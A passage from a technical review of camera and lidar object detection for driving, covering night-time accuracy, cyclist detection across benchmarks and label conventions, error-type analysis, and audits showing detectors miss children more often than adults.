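| 30% | 70% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| 0% | 100% | 42.3% | 76.3% |

Replacing 30% of the day images with night images raised the night score by almost 10 points but lowered the day score by 11. With a fixed total, each night image displaces a day image. Pavlitska and colleagues instead added one set to the other, and their day score barely fell.

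The 76.3% in the last row is weak evidence of how well the night-only detector would do on new night images, because nearly all of the 5,000 night test images must have been in its training set. It trained on 31,890 images, and by the study's own count the dataset has only 31,900 night images. Detectors usually score better on images they have already seen. The row therefore doesn't establish that a night-trained detector does better at night than a day-trained detector does by day, and it doesn't rule out missing signal in night images. The overlap also undermines the study's advice to use only night images for a detector intended for night use.

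The middle rows are odd too. The night score falls by 10 points when the share of night images rises from 50% to 70%, and the day score falls by over 4 points when the share of day images rises from 50% to 70%. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that careful selection of images matters more than quantity. They found a similar night-time dip with three other networks, so the cause is probably how they assembled the image sets, not YOLOv5s. Some overlap between training and test images in the 50:50 run would produce the same pattern. The safest conclusion from the table is that a day-trained detector improves considerably at night when its training set includes some night images.

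Twilight images also helped. When Lin and colleagues added about 3,500 images of dusk and dawn to the night-only set, the detector's daytime score rose from 42.3% to 49.9%. Adding the same number to the day-only set raised the night score by 1.5 points, from 43.6% to 45.1%. This smaller gain, from day to night, is the one that matters for a detector developed in daylight.

### Adapting a daytime detector without night labels

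Labelling night images is expensive, so researchers have tried to adapt day-trained detectors using unlabelled night images, an approach called domain adaptation. *Debiased Teacher for Day-to-Night Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, by Cui, Li and colleagues, presented one such method in 2025 at ICCV, a computer-vision conference. The method uses 36,728 labelled day images and 27,971 unlabelled night images from BDD100K.

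The method first trains a detector on the labelled day images. It also makes artificial night images from them by reducing the brightness, adding shot noise and read noise, and overlaying lens flare. A copy of the detector, called the teacher, then predicts boxes on the real night images, and a second copy, the student, trains on some of these boxes as if they were human labels. Training on wrong boxes can reinforce the errors, so the method keeps a box only if its confidence is high enough for its class or if the teacher's and student's predictions match. The student also trains on composite images that place objects from artificial night scenes into real ones, and vice versa. The teacher's parameters follow a running average of the student's.

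Cui and colleagues compared the adapted detector with one trained only on the labelled day images and another trained on night images with human labels. All three use Faster R-CNN, an older camera detector. The table gives average precision on 3,929 night images. "Rider" is the dataset's class for people on two-wheelers.

| Training | Person | Rider | Bicycle | Car | Mean of nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
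| Labelled day images | 50.0% | 28.9% | 39.5% | 66.6% | 45.6% |
| Adapted with unlabelled night images | 52.8% | 35.7% | 46.0% | 63.2% | 51.4% |
| Labelled night images | 52.1% | 35.0% | 41.8% | 73.6% | 51.4% |

The means in the last column are averages of the nine class scores that Cui and colleagues report. Their own means are 41.1%, 50.9% and 46.2%, which would put the adapted detector almost 5 points ahead of the one trained on labelled night images. But 41.1% and 46.2% are the sums of the nine scores divided by ten, probably because they include a score of zero for BDD100K's tenth class, trains, which has only 143 instances in Lin and colleagues' count. When all the means are calculated by dividing by nine, the adapted detector ties with the one trained on labelled night images.

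Tying with the night-trained detector is still a strong result for a method that uses no night labels. On average, the method closes the full 5.8-point gap between the day-trained and night-trained detectors. The results vary widely by class, however. The adapted detector is better than the night-trained one on bicycles and slightly better on people and riders, but it is 10 points worse on cars, where it is worse than even the day-trained detector.

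The detector trained on labelled night images is also a weak upper limit, because it never saw the labelled day images. Pavlitska and colleagues found that training on both day and night images beats training on night images alone. On two other datasets, one simulated and one recorded in severe weather, Cui and colleagues' adapted detector beat the night-trained one by more than 5 points, probably for the same reason.

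They also switched on the parts of the method one after another. The score on BDD100K started at 45.8%. Darkening the day images added 0.8 points, simulated noise another 1.6 and simulated flare 0.7. The gains depend partly on the order of the steps, but noise helped more than darkening. None of these steps gave the camera more light or the detector more labels, so part of the night gap exists because day-trained detectors are unfamiliar with noisy images, even where the images still contain enough information.

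Other methods address the same gap. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) uses a large network pretrained on unlabelled images to label the night scenes, and its detector scored 9.2 points higher on clear nights than an earlier teacher-student method. *Bridging Day and Night* (2026) uses generative models to turn day images into night ones. Some of the older translation methods it tested made detection worse than training on day images alone. Generative models can hallucinate objects, such as lights that were not in the original image, and the detector then learns from images that no longer match their labels.

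Synthetic night images are also a poor substitute for real ones in testing. In *Improving Semantic Coverage*, the detector trained on day images scored 7.3% on real night images but more than 20% on synthetic ones. The detector trained on both day and night images scored 44.5% on real night images but 34.1% on synthetic ones.

### Differences between day and night test sets

All these comparisons necessarily use different images for day and night, so part of any gap in detection can come from what the images contain rather than from the lighting.

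Some classes may be missing from the night set. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of highway work zones, uses the scoring rules of nuScenes, a large public collection of camera, lidar and radar recordings. Its night evaluation leaves out buses, motorcycles and pedestrians because they have too few labels. According to its documentation, the day and night totals should not be compared directly.

A detector with an average precision of 60% on each of ten classes has an mAP of 60%. If three classes do not occur at night and the scoring software gives them zero, mAP drops to 42% even though the detector works as well as before. If the software averages over the other seven classes instead, mAP rises if the three missing ones were the hardest. The remedy is to average only over classes that occur in both sets and to report the score for each class.

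Pavlitska and colleagues' results suggest that image content strongly affects mAP. Their YOLOv7 detector trained on day and night images scored 78.7% on images with an undefined time of day, 19 points more than on day images. The lack of a time label does not make objects easier to detect, so the difference must come from the scenes or the mix of classes.

Object size also matters. In the 50:50 run of Lin and colleagues' experiment, day and night scores were almost identical. The tables in *A Study on Data Selection for Object Detection in Various Lighting Conditions* also break the results down by size, using the stricter mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

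| Object size | Day | Night | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.6% | 35.7% | 0.9 points |
| Small (up to 32 × 32 pixels) | 18.2% | 15.9% | 2.3 points |
| Medium | 44.4% | 40.1% | 4.3 points |
| Large (over 96 × 96 pixels) | 57.8% | 50.8% | 7.0 points |

The day-night gap is larger within every size band than it is overall. The most likely explanation is that the night images contain a higher share of large objects, which are easier to detect and so raise the overall night score. The 50:50 result therefore does not show that balancing the training data eliminates the problem.

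Occlusion can distort the comparison in the same way. Streets are often emptier at night, so fewer people may stand behind other people or parked cars. The next table shows an invented detector with lower recall at night in each of four pedestrian groups.

| Pedestrians | Share by day | Recall by day | Share at night | Recall at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fully visible | 20% | 95% | 50% | 90% |
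| Large, partly hidden | 20% | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| Small, fully visible | 30% | 75% | 30% | 60% |
| Small, partly hidden | 30% | 50% | 10% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 72.5% | 100% | 73.5% |

Overall recall is one percentage point higher at night because half of the night pedestrians are large and fully visible. Weighting the night results by each group's daytime share makes the comparison fair. Matching only the shares of large and small pedestrians lowers night recall to 66.9%. Matching the shares of all four groups lowers it to 0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 35 = 60.5%, which is 12 points below the daytime figure.

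Matching can also shrink a gap if the night set contains more small or hidden people. The unmatched figure estimates how many people the detector will find in night scenes like those in the test set, while the matched figure estimates how much lighting contributes to the gap. Matching can still overcorrect. Distant people look smaller, and those beyond the headlamps may be missing from the labels because of the darkness that the analyst is trying to measure.

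That problem affects every night score based on camera images, because annotators can mark only the people they can make out. A pedestrian who is invisible in the image counts neither as found nor as missed. This inflates recall, most of all in the darkest images. Labels from a sensor that does not depend on visible light would reduce the bias.

### Thermal cameras, radar and lidar

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm bodies emit. People emit about as much at night as by day, and the road around them is usually cooler after dark, so people often stand out better at night. Bouzoulas and colleagues trained detectors on KAIST's daytime thermal images and used them to find pedestrians in the dark. The best reached an mAP of 68.8%, compared with 44.2% for the best colour-camera detector. The difference is large, but its exact size is unreliable because the two scores come from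 different sets of recordings.

Bouzoulas and colleagues then copied the thermal detectors' boxes onto the matching colour images and trained colour detectors on them. These detectors did better than ones trained on the dataset's human labels, with the best network scoring 44.2% against 39.7%. This is possibly because the human labels include people who are barely visible in the colour image, and a detector cannot learn much from a box with nothing recognisable in it. However, thermal cameras have lower resolution than colour cameras, and an object at the same temperature as its surroundings can disappear from the thermal image.

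Radar is just as indifferent to darkness, but its poor resolution of shape remains a weakness, as the first "vehicle" label in Tempe showed.

Lidar is the sensor most often credited with solving night detection, because it supplies its own light. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the US agency for road infrastructure, tested that claim on a closed course in *Enhancing Vulnerable Road User Detection and Volumetric Data Quality With Lidar Sensors* (December 2024). A roadside lidar with commercial software monitored adults, a child-sized dummy, cyclists, and scooter and wheelchair users crossing a road. FHWA ran each combination of road user, speed, place and time of day eight times.

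For people crossing alone, the lidar system detected 53% by day and 53% at night. (FHWA gives an overall rate of 79.88% for all trials, but its own counts come to about 46%.) Darkness made no measurable difference, which supports the physical argument for lidar. But the system was far from reliable in either condition, and its failures depended heavily on who was crossing:

| Road user | Detected by day | Detected at night |
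|---|---|---|
| Single adult | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Cyclist | 20 of 32 | 17 of 32 |
| Scooter user | 13 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Child-sized dummy | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

With so few trials, chance could easily explain the difference between 20 and 17 cyclists, but not the difference between adults on foot and cyclists. The software also failed to distinguish the cyclists it did detect from pedestrians.

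The sensor's coarse resolution may explain some of the misses. Its 32 laser channels cover a vertical angle of 40 degrees. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are about 1.3 degrees apart, or 1.1 metres at 50 metres away, so one or two beams would hit a child-sized dummy 1.16 metres tall. FHWA cautions that the dummy's path may also not have suited the sensor's set-up.

The trial tested one fixed sensor with software designed for counting people, so its detection rates do not apply to a self-driving car with several lidars and its own detector. But it does show that even a sensor that works in the dark can miss some kinds of road user at night. Cyclists' speed affected their detection more than light did. At the intersection, the system detected 12 of 16 cyclists who crossed at 5 mph but only 1 of 16 who crossed at 10 mph, possibly because the faster riders left the monitored area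 before the software registered a crossing.

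## Cyclists on public driving benchmarks

Cui and colleagues tested detectors on BDD100K's night images, and every detector scored at least 17 points lower on riders than on pedestrians. Detectors also score lower on cyclists than on pedestrians in benchmarks recorded mostly by day, so darkness cannot fully explain the gap. The gap ranges from almost nothing to more than 30 points, depending on the dataset's labels and sensors.

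### Scores on nuScenes and Waymo

nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, and the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded in several American cities, both publish lidar data with labelled boxes. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PointSlice*, introduced a lidar detector of that name and tabulated its scores by class alongside those of earlier detectors. The first table gives AP on the nuScenes validation set.

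| Detector | Cars | Pedestrians | Motorcycles | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNeXt | 83.9% | 84.6% | 62.8% | 50.0% |
| FSDv2 | 84.4% | 86.9% | 69.5% | 57.4% |
| SAFDNet | 87.6% | 87.8% | 75.5% | 58.0% |
| PointSlice | 87.9% | 88.1% | 73.7% | 58.0% |

PointSlice scores 8 points higher on bicycles than VoxelNeXt, but its bicycle score is still 30 points below its pedestrian score. A model with a higher overall score can still do worse on bicycles. On the separate nuScenes test set, PointSlice has a higher mAP than FSDv2 (67.6% against 66.2%) but scores 10 points lower on bicycles (41.5% against 51.7%). PointSlice's bicycle score is 16.5 points lower on the test set than on the validation set, while its pedestrian score is nearly the same. Each set has only 150 scenes, so the score for a rare class can depend heavily on which scenes the set contains.

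On Waymo's validation set, the same four detectors do almost as well on cyclists as on pedestrians. Level 1 covers objects with more than five lidar points, and Level 2 adds objects with as few as one.

| Detector | Pedestrians, Level 1 | Cyclists, Level 1 | Pedestrians, Level 2 | Cyclists, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNeXt | 81.5% | 76.1% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| FSDv2 | 84.8% | 80.7% | 77.4% | 77.9% |
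| SAFDNet | 84.7% | 80.0% | 77.3% | 77.2% |
| PointSlice | 84.1% | 77.9% | 76.4% | 75.1% |

The detectors score 4 to 6 points lower on cyclists than on pedestrians at Level 1. At Level 2, which adds objects with only a handful of lidar points, the gap is about a point or less, and FSDv2 does slightly better on cyclists. From Level 1 to Level 2, VoxelNeXt's score drops by 8 points on pedestrians but by less than 3 on cyclists, which suggests that a smaller share of Waymo's cyclists have so few lidar points.

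The two benchmarks also score boxes differently. As *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains, nuScenes accepts a predicted box if its centre is close enough to the annotated centre, measured along the ground. It averages AP over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and scores pedestrians and two-wheelers only within 40 metres of the vehicle. Waymo requires the predicted and annotated boxes to overlap in three dimensions and scores objects farther away. The nuScenes rules are more lenient in both respects, so they are unlikely to explain its low bicycle scores.

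nuScenes also leaves out objects that returned no lidar or radar signal. If every laser beam passes through or beside a distant bicycle, the benchmark doesn't count it as a miss. Nor do these tables separate day from night, so they cannot show how well any of the detectors finds cyclists in the dark.

### What counts as a cyclist

Part of the difference between the benchmarks comes from their labels. The nuScenes "bicycle" class includes bicycles that nobody is riding. Waymo provides boxes for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, but not for riderless bicycles. Simons (2024), in *SenseBike Dataset*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, explains that Waymo labels a person as a cyclist once they take up the riding position and as a pedestrian again once they start to dismount. Under this rule, Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle in Tempe, would be labeled a pedestrian.

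KITTI, Cityscapes and BDD100K add two more conventions:

| Dataset | Person riding a bicycle | Parked bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | One "cyclist" box around both | No class of its own |
| Waymo | One "cyclist" box around both | No box |
| nuScenes | One "bicycle" box around both | "Bicycle" box, marked as having no rider |
| BDD100K | Separate "rider" and "bicycle" boxes | "Bicycle" box |
| Cityscapes | Separate "rider" and "bicycle" outlines | "Bicycle" outline |

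Suppose a camera detector trained with KITTI's labels sees a cyclist from the side and a parked bicycle, and returns a "cyclist" box around each. KITTI's labels make the first box correct and the second a false positive, so precision is 50%. Under nuScenes' convention, the nearest class is "bicycle", and both boxes are correct. (The nuScenes scoring software ignores bicycles in racks, so the parked one would have to stand elsewhere.)

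With BDD100K's labels, the result depends on whether an engineer maps "cyclist" to "rider" or "bicycle". If the engineer chooses "rider", the parked bicycle is a false positive, and the box around the cyclist probably fails too. From the side, a cyclist and bicycle might fill a box 1.8 metres wide and 1.8 metres high, while the rider alone fills one 0.7 metres wide and 1.5 metres high. The IoU is then (0.7 × 1.5)/(1.8 × 1.8), or 0.32, well below the usual threshold of 0.5, so precision is zero. If the engineer chooses "bicycle", both boxes count as correct, because a bicycle 1.8 metres long and 1.1 metres high has an IoU of 0.61 with the box around the cyclist and bicycle. However, the scoring software also records a missed rider.

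Seen from behind, the cyclist and bicycle together fill a box about 0.6 metres wide and 1.8 metres high, and the rider alone fills one of the same width and 1.5 metres high. The IoU rises to 0.83, so the "rider" translation succeeds from this angle. Cityscapes scores outlines instead of boxes, but an outline drawn around both the rider and the bicycle causes the same problem.

Counts of cyclists also depend on the labels. Simons's thesis gives two counts for View-of-Delft, a Dutch driving dataset: 10,800 cyclists, or about 9% of the boxes, and 36,000 "bicycles", or 29%. Simons cites the 29% as an unusually high share of cyclists, but the larger count probably includes bicycles without riders.

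Parked bicycles may lower nuScenes' bicycle scores, because they are thinner than ridden ones and often stand close together or behind other objects, but they are probably not the only cause. A third dataset, Argoverse 2, has separate classes for bicycles and bicyclists, and Liu and colleagues report that PointSlice scores 50.5% on bicycles, 42.2% on bicyclists and 69.8% on pedestrians there. The gap between bicyclists and pedestrians therefore remains in that dataset even when riderless bicycles are in a separate class. Because nuScenes marks which bicycles have riders, engineers can measure recall on ridden bicycles directly.

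### Thin frames and sparse lidar

Most of the area within a bicycle's outline is empty space. As in the earlier example of motion blur, a frame tube is only about 2 pixels wide in a camera image at 20 metres. Many detectors shrink the image before processing it to save time, and they may then miss the bicycle's frame.

Lidar beams can miss the frame. Beams 0.2° apart horizontally are about 10 cm apart at 30 metres, so a vertical tube 3.5 cm thick has roughly a one-in-three chance of being hit at any given height. Real beams have some width, so one may also clip the tube and return a weak echo. A torso 45 cm wide would catch four or five beams. The vertical spacing is usually coarser. At 30 metres, a 32-beam lidar like the one in FHWA's trial would put only two or three rows of points on a cyclist 1.8 metres tall, and one or two on a parked bicycle 1.1 metres high.

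A cyclist's outline also changes more with viewing angle than a pedestrian's. At 30 metres, a cyclist seen from the side spans about 17 horizontal beam positions, but one seen from behind spans about 6 and looks much like a person on foot. Simons found that automatic labels for cyclists seen from behind often had the right position but the wrong heading.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of sparse data by deleting lidar points at random. The table gives PointSlice's Level 1 AP on Waymo.

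| Lidar points kept | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Cyclists behind pedestrians by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 77.9% | 6.2 points |
| 60% | 78.2% | 80.6% | 70.9% | 9.7 points |
| 30% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 53.9% | 17.1 points |

Removing 70% of the lidar points lowers AP for cyclists by 24 points, almost twice the drop for pedestrians and three times the drop for vehicles. This sensitivity to point density probably explains much of the difference between Waymo and nuScenes. According to Simons, Waymo's five lidars record about 177,000 points per frame and nuScenes' single lidar about 30,000. Even with 70% of its points removed, a Waymo frame has more points than a nuScenes frame. The experiment may overstate the effect, though, because a detector trained on sparse data would probably perform better on it.

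Distance also reduces the number of lidar points on an object. Within 30 metres on Waymo, PointSlice scores only 2 points lower on cyclists than on pedestrians at Level 1. The difference grows to 9 points between 30 and 50 metres and 14.5 points beyond 50 metres. An average over all distances would show a moderate gap and hide that it is small nearby and large far away.

A second type of sensor helps less than one might expect. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the nuScenes validation set and recorded which objects each one found. The last column below gives the share of objects that both would miss if their misses were independent, calculated by multiplying the two miss rates.

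| Class | Found by camera | Found by lidar | Found by neither | Neither, if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 57.4% | 71.7% | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Pedestrians | 42.1% | 49.2% | 37.1% | 29.4% |
| Bicycles | 35.5% | 39.8% | 46.0% | 38.8% |

Both detectors miss 46% of bicycles. In every class, they miss the same objects more often than chance would predict, probably because distance and occlusion affect both sensors. A safety argument based on multiplying the two miss rates would therefore be too optimistic.

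The 46% does not mean that a car would overlook almost half of the bicycles near it. Cao and colleagues counted 187,544 objects, but only about 122,000 in the same validation set are within nuScenes' scoring range, so many of the objects they counted must be far away or otherwise outside the official evaluation. They also required a bird's-eye-view IoU above 0.3, which is harder to achieve for narrow objects. If a detector places a bicycle 0.6 metres wide 35 cm too far to one side, the IoU is 0.25/0.95, or 0.26, which is below the threshold. The same error on a car 1.9 metres wide gives an IoU of 0.69. A detector that combines both sensors might also find some bicycles that neither single-sensor detector finds.

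### Few training examples

Researchers often attribute weak cyclist detection to a lack of training data. Cyclists are rare in public driving datasets. In Simons's comparison, nuScenes has 11,800 bicycle boxes, or 1% of its total, and 19 pedestrian boxes for each bicycle box. Waymo has 67,000 cyclist boxes, but these are only 0.56% of its total, with 42 pedestrian boxes for each cyclist box.

Cyclists are an even smaller share of the labels in Waymo than in nuScenes, so rarity does not explain why the gap is so much larger on nuScenes. Waymo's higher count of cyclist boxes is also less of an advantage than it seems, because its annotators labelled ten frames per second, compared with two for nuScenes. Added up across individual cyclists, Waymo's 67,000 boxes cover 6,700 seconds, and the 11,800 nuScenes boxes cover 5,900 seconds.

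Motorcycles are about as rare as bicycles in nuScenes, but PointSlice scores almost 16 points higher on them. A motorcycle is bulkier and has fewer gaps for laser beams to pass through, so shape probably matters as well as the number of examples.

Liu and colleagues also trained PointSlice on 20% of the Waymo data and then on all of it. Using all the data raised Level 1 AP by 2.5 points for cyclists, 1.5 for vehicles and 1.2 for pedestrians. Cyclists gained most, as one would expect of the rarest class, but the gain was small. Researchers usually reduce Waymo to 20% by keeping every fifth frame, which keeps nearly all the same cyclists. If Liu and colleagues did this, the full dataset mostly added more views of those cyclists, so their result is little evidence of how much new cyclists would help.

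### Sorting errors by type

A detector may have a low AP for cyclists because it overlooks them, labels them as pedestrians or draws poor boxes around them. AP combines these errors into one score, so engineers use error-type analysis to separate them and decide what to fix. In an influential 2012 version, Hoiem and colleagues sorted false positives into poorly placed boxes, confusion with similar or dissimilar classes, and confusion with background. They also measured how properties such as size and occlusion affected detection.

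TIDE, a tool that Bolya and colleagues released in 2020, sorts detection errors into six types, including missed objects. By default, it uses two IoU thresholds, 0.5 for a good match and 0.1 for any meaningful overlap.

| Error type | Definition | Example with a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | No correct box, and no wrong-class or badly placed box that accounts for the object | The detector returns nothing |
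| Wrong class | Good match with an object of another class | "Pedestrian" box around a cyclist seen from behind |
| Badly placed | Right class, but IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | "Cyclist" box around the rider without the bicycle |
| Wrong class and badly placed | Another class, and IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | "Pedestrian" box around the rider without the bicycle |
| Duplicate | Good match with an object that a more confident box has already claimed | Second "cyclist" box on the same person |
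| Background | IoU below 0.1 with every labelled object | "Cyclist" box around a signpost |

TIDE then corrects one type of error at a time and recalculates AP. For example, it changes a wrong label to the right one or deletes a duplicate. The increase in AP measures how much that type of error had lowered the score.

The invented test set from earlier has four cyclists and five "cyclist" boxes, which are right, right, wrong, right and wrong in descending order of confidence. AP is 0.69. Suppose the first wrong box surrounds a signpost and the second is a duplicate. The detector also boxed the fourth cyclist, with the highest confidence of any box, but labelled it "pedestrian".

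- Deleting the signpost box raises AP to 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 0.75.
- Deleting the duplicate leaves AP at 0.69, because it ranks below every correct box.
- Correcting the "pedestrian" label raises AP to 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8) = 0.95.

Most of the lost AP comes from confusing cyclists with pedestrians, so the engineers should work on telling the two apart before making the detector more sensitive. The gains from correcting each type of error separately do not generally add up to the gain from correcting them all at once, so these gains are best used to rank problems.

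Wrong labels matter because driving software often uses an object's class to predict its movement. Suppose a cyclist is riding at 5 m/s towards the path of a car that will arrive in 2 seconds, and is 5 metres from that path. If the software labels the cyclist a pedestrian and assumes a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, it predicts that the cyclist will cover 2.8 metres and still be more than 2 metres from the path when the car arrives. The cyclist will actually reach the path in 1 second.

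Once the software has tracked the person for several frames, it can use their measured speed instead of relying on the label, unless it discards the track when the label changes, as Uber's software did. The label therefore matters most when a cyclist has just come into view or is about to set off.

For emergency braking, detecting a cyclist at all may matter more than assigning the right label. If a detector labels 70 of 100 cyclists correctly, labels 18 as pedestrians and misses the other 12, its recall is 70% when the class must be correct and 88% when class is ignored. Both figures are useful because the car may wrongly predict how the 18 mislabeled cyclists will move and may not react at all to the 12 it missed.

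The dataset's labels also affect this analysis. A "cyclist" box on a parked bicycle is a background error under Waymo's convention, although the detector has found a real object. Simons saw this error often in automatic labels, along with actual cyclists who had both a "cyclist" and a "pedestrian" box. TIDE would count the extra "pedestrian" box as a wrong-class error even though the detector had also labelled the cyclist correctly.

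### Training on data recorded from a bicycle

One way to collect more examples of cyclists is to record sensor data where they ride. Simons fitted three lidars to an electric bicycle, the SenseBike, and recorded 77,474 combined point clouds in and around Delft over nearly two and a half hours. Labelling 600 frames by hand took almost 70 hours, so Simons used those frames for testing and generated the training labels automatically.

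The labelling software first ran an ensemble of detectors trained on existing driving datasets and merged their overlapping boxes. It accepted cyclist boxes with confidence above 0.6. It kept those with confidence between 0.3 and 0.6 only if a tracker could link them to enough confident detections in other frames, with a stricter test for stationary objects to exclude parked bicycles. It also removed pedestrian boxes that largely overlapped a cyclist. This produced about 104,000 cyclist labels, 16.7% of the total. When checked against the hand-made labels on the test frames, 95% of the automatic cyclist boxes were correct, but the boxes covered only 80% of the cyclists.

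Simons trained detectors on these labels and compared two of them with versions trained on Waymo. The table gives AP on the 600 test frames. A box counts as correct if its centre is within 1 metre of the true one.

| Detector | Training data | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel R-CNN | Waymo | 88% | 34% | 41% |
| Voxel R-CNN | SenseBike | 90% | 62% | 81% |
| PV-RCNN++ | Waymo | 91% | 25% | 35% |
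| PV-RCNN++ | SenseBike | 87% | 60% | 82% |

A third detector, CenterPoint, scored highest on cyclists, at 85% in the thesis abstract and 84% in its conclusion. Simons notes that CenterPoint scores 81% on cyclists in the Waymo data and attributes the higher SenseBike score to the large number of cyclists in those recordings. But the Waymo score is based on box overlap, and scoring the SenseBike detectors that way lowers their cyclist AP by up to 10 points. The two scores also come from different streets and sensors, so comparing them cannot show that the SenseBike data produce a better detector.

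The comparison in the table is fairer because it uses the same test frames, but more cyclists in the training data are only one possible reason for the gain. The Waymo-trained detectors received data from unfamiliar sensors mounted low on a bicycle that leaned by up to 16.5° in a turn. Retraining also raised pedestrian AP by 28 and 35 points, which suggests that much of the improvement came from adapting to the new viewpoint and sensors.

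The test set is also narrow, with two 30-second sequences, one of them on a busy cycle path. Its 2,036 cyclist boxes are therefore repeated views of far fewer people. Simons made the training recordings between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. in clear weather, so the experiment provides no evidence about cyclists at night.

A similar experiment in Munich gave consistent results. In *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform*, Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues (2026) further trained four nuScenes-trained detectors on 941 automatically labelled frames from another bicycle. The detectors' cyclist AP rose from 47.0–59.5% to 73.5–77.7%. The automatic labels scored only 60.2% on cyclists against human labels, so the detectors learned to find cyclists that the labelling software missed.

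Before the extra training, all four detectors scored lower on pedestrians than on cyclists, the reverse of their results on nuScenes. Finkbeiner and colleagues found that the detectors often mistook poles and plants for people from the low sensor position. Which class scores lower therefore depends on sensor position as well as on the detector.

The new training frames contained only 2,131 cyclist boxes but raised cyclist AP by 18 to 27 points, whereas five times as much Waymo data improved PointSlice by 2.5 points. Data that match the sensors and streets of the test evidently help far more than extra data of the kind already used for training. However, the Munich test set has only 86 frames from three scenes, and Finkbeiner and colleagues, like Simons, tested only on recordings from the bicycle. To find out whether such data would help a self-driving car, researchers would need to train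 a car's detector with and without them and compare its recall on cyclists recorded from the car.

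## Pedestrian detectors audited by lighting, size, occlusion and age

Driving datasets label cyclists but rarely record whether a pedestrian is a child. To compare miss rates for children and adults, researchers have to label the people in existing images by hand and then score detectors on each group. These audits have found large gaps, especially between children and adults, but the causes are much harder to identify.

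### Eight detectors tested on children and adults

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li et al., 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets. CityPersons and EuroCity-Day contain only daytime images, EuroCity-Night only night images, and BDD100K both. Four are general object detectors, including YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, and the other four detect only pedestrians. Two annotators labelled each person independently, and a third settled disagreements. The audit uses 20,115 labels for age (child or adult), 16,070 for gender and 3,513 for skin tone. A pedestrian counts as detected when the IoU between the predicted and labelled boxes is above 0.5.

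On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. Every detector missed more children than adults in every dataset. The average gap between women and men was 1.2 points, and the gap between people with light and dark skin was 0.4 points.

Li and colleagues checked each gap with a two-proportion z-test, which compares the difference between two miss rates with the difference that chance alone would typically produce:

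z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' miss rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group, and p is the miss rate for both groups combined. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, which the audit counts as significant. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 591 children, which leaves 19,524 adults. YOLOX missed 42.5% of the children and 12.6% of the adults, so z is about 21. Of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, 30 show a significant age gap, far more than chance would produce across 32 tests.

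The test shows that the gap is real in these images, but not why it exists. Because there were so few children, Li and colleagues also discarded up to 80% of the adults at random, and the gap barely changed. This was to be expected, since removing adults at random does not change the share of them that a detector misses, so this check does not explain the gap either. To learn whether a shortage of children in the training data causes the gap, they would have had to retrain the detectors.

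Hand labelling also leaves out some of the hardest cases. The detectors missed 20.3% of men and 21.5% of women but 23.8% of all adults, so they must have missed adults without a gender label at a higher rate than either group. Those adults were presumably too small, hidden or poorly lit for the annotators to judge their gender, so the gender comparison covers pedestrians who are easier than average to see.

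### Children at night

The average miss rate for children rose from 41.3% by day to 63.2% at night, and the gap between children and adults grew from 22.5 to 25.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude from the wider gap that low brightness amplifies the bias against children. The pattern changes when their results are averaged separately for the two kinds of detector.

| Miss rate | Adults by day | Children by day | Adults at night | Children at night |
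|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four general detectors | 8.1% | 33.3% | 12.7% | 46.1% |
| Four pedestrian-only detectors | 29.5% | 49.2% | 62.7% | 80.3% |
| All eight | 18.8% | 41.3% | 37.7% | 63.2% |

For the general detectors, the gap between the miss rates for children and adults grew from 25 percentage points by day to 33 at night. For the pedestrian-only detectors, it shrank slightly, from 20 to 18 points, because they missed most adults as well at night. Across the eight detectors, the difference rose at night, but the ratio fell, from missing children 2.2 times as often as adults to 1.7 times as often. The difference is more useful for road safety because it gives the number of additional children missed out of every hundred.

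There is strong evidence that these detectors miss many more children than adults at night, but only weak evidence that darkness widens the gap. Each night percentage for children corresponds to a whole number out of 71, so the night images included only 71 children. Chance could easily account for the 3-point rise in the average gap with a sample that small. Li and colleagues tested whether there was a gap at night, but not whether it was larger than the daytime gap. The day and night images also come partly from different datasets, so differences in cameras and streets may contribute to the rise.

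Women fared slightly worse than men at night. The gap was 0.1 points by day and 3.4 at night, and all eight detectors missed a higher share of women in the dark. Li and colleagues did not identify the cause. They suggest editing images to raise brightness and contrast, which they expect would reduce such gaps. Their contrast results offer little support for this for children, because the average age gap was 18.1 points in the highest-contrast images and 18.3 in the lowest-contrast ones.

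### A skin-tone gap that disappeared

The first version of the audit appeared in August 2023 under the title *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. The later version reversed the claim in that title, but the figures for age and gender hardly changed. The table gives the average difference in miss rate between groups. A negative number means the detectors missed a smaller share of the first group.

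| Comparison | Early version, day | Early version, night | Later version, day | Later version, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children minus adults | 22.1 points | 26.6 points | 22.5 points | 25.5 points |
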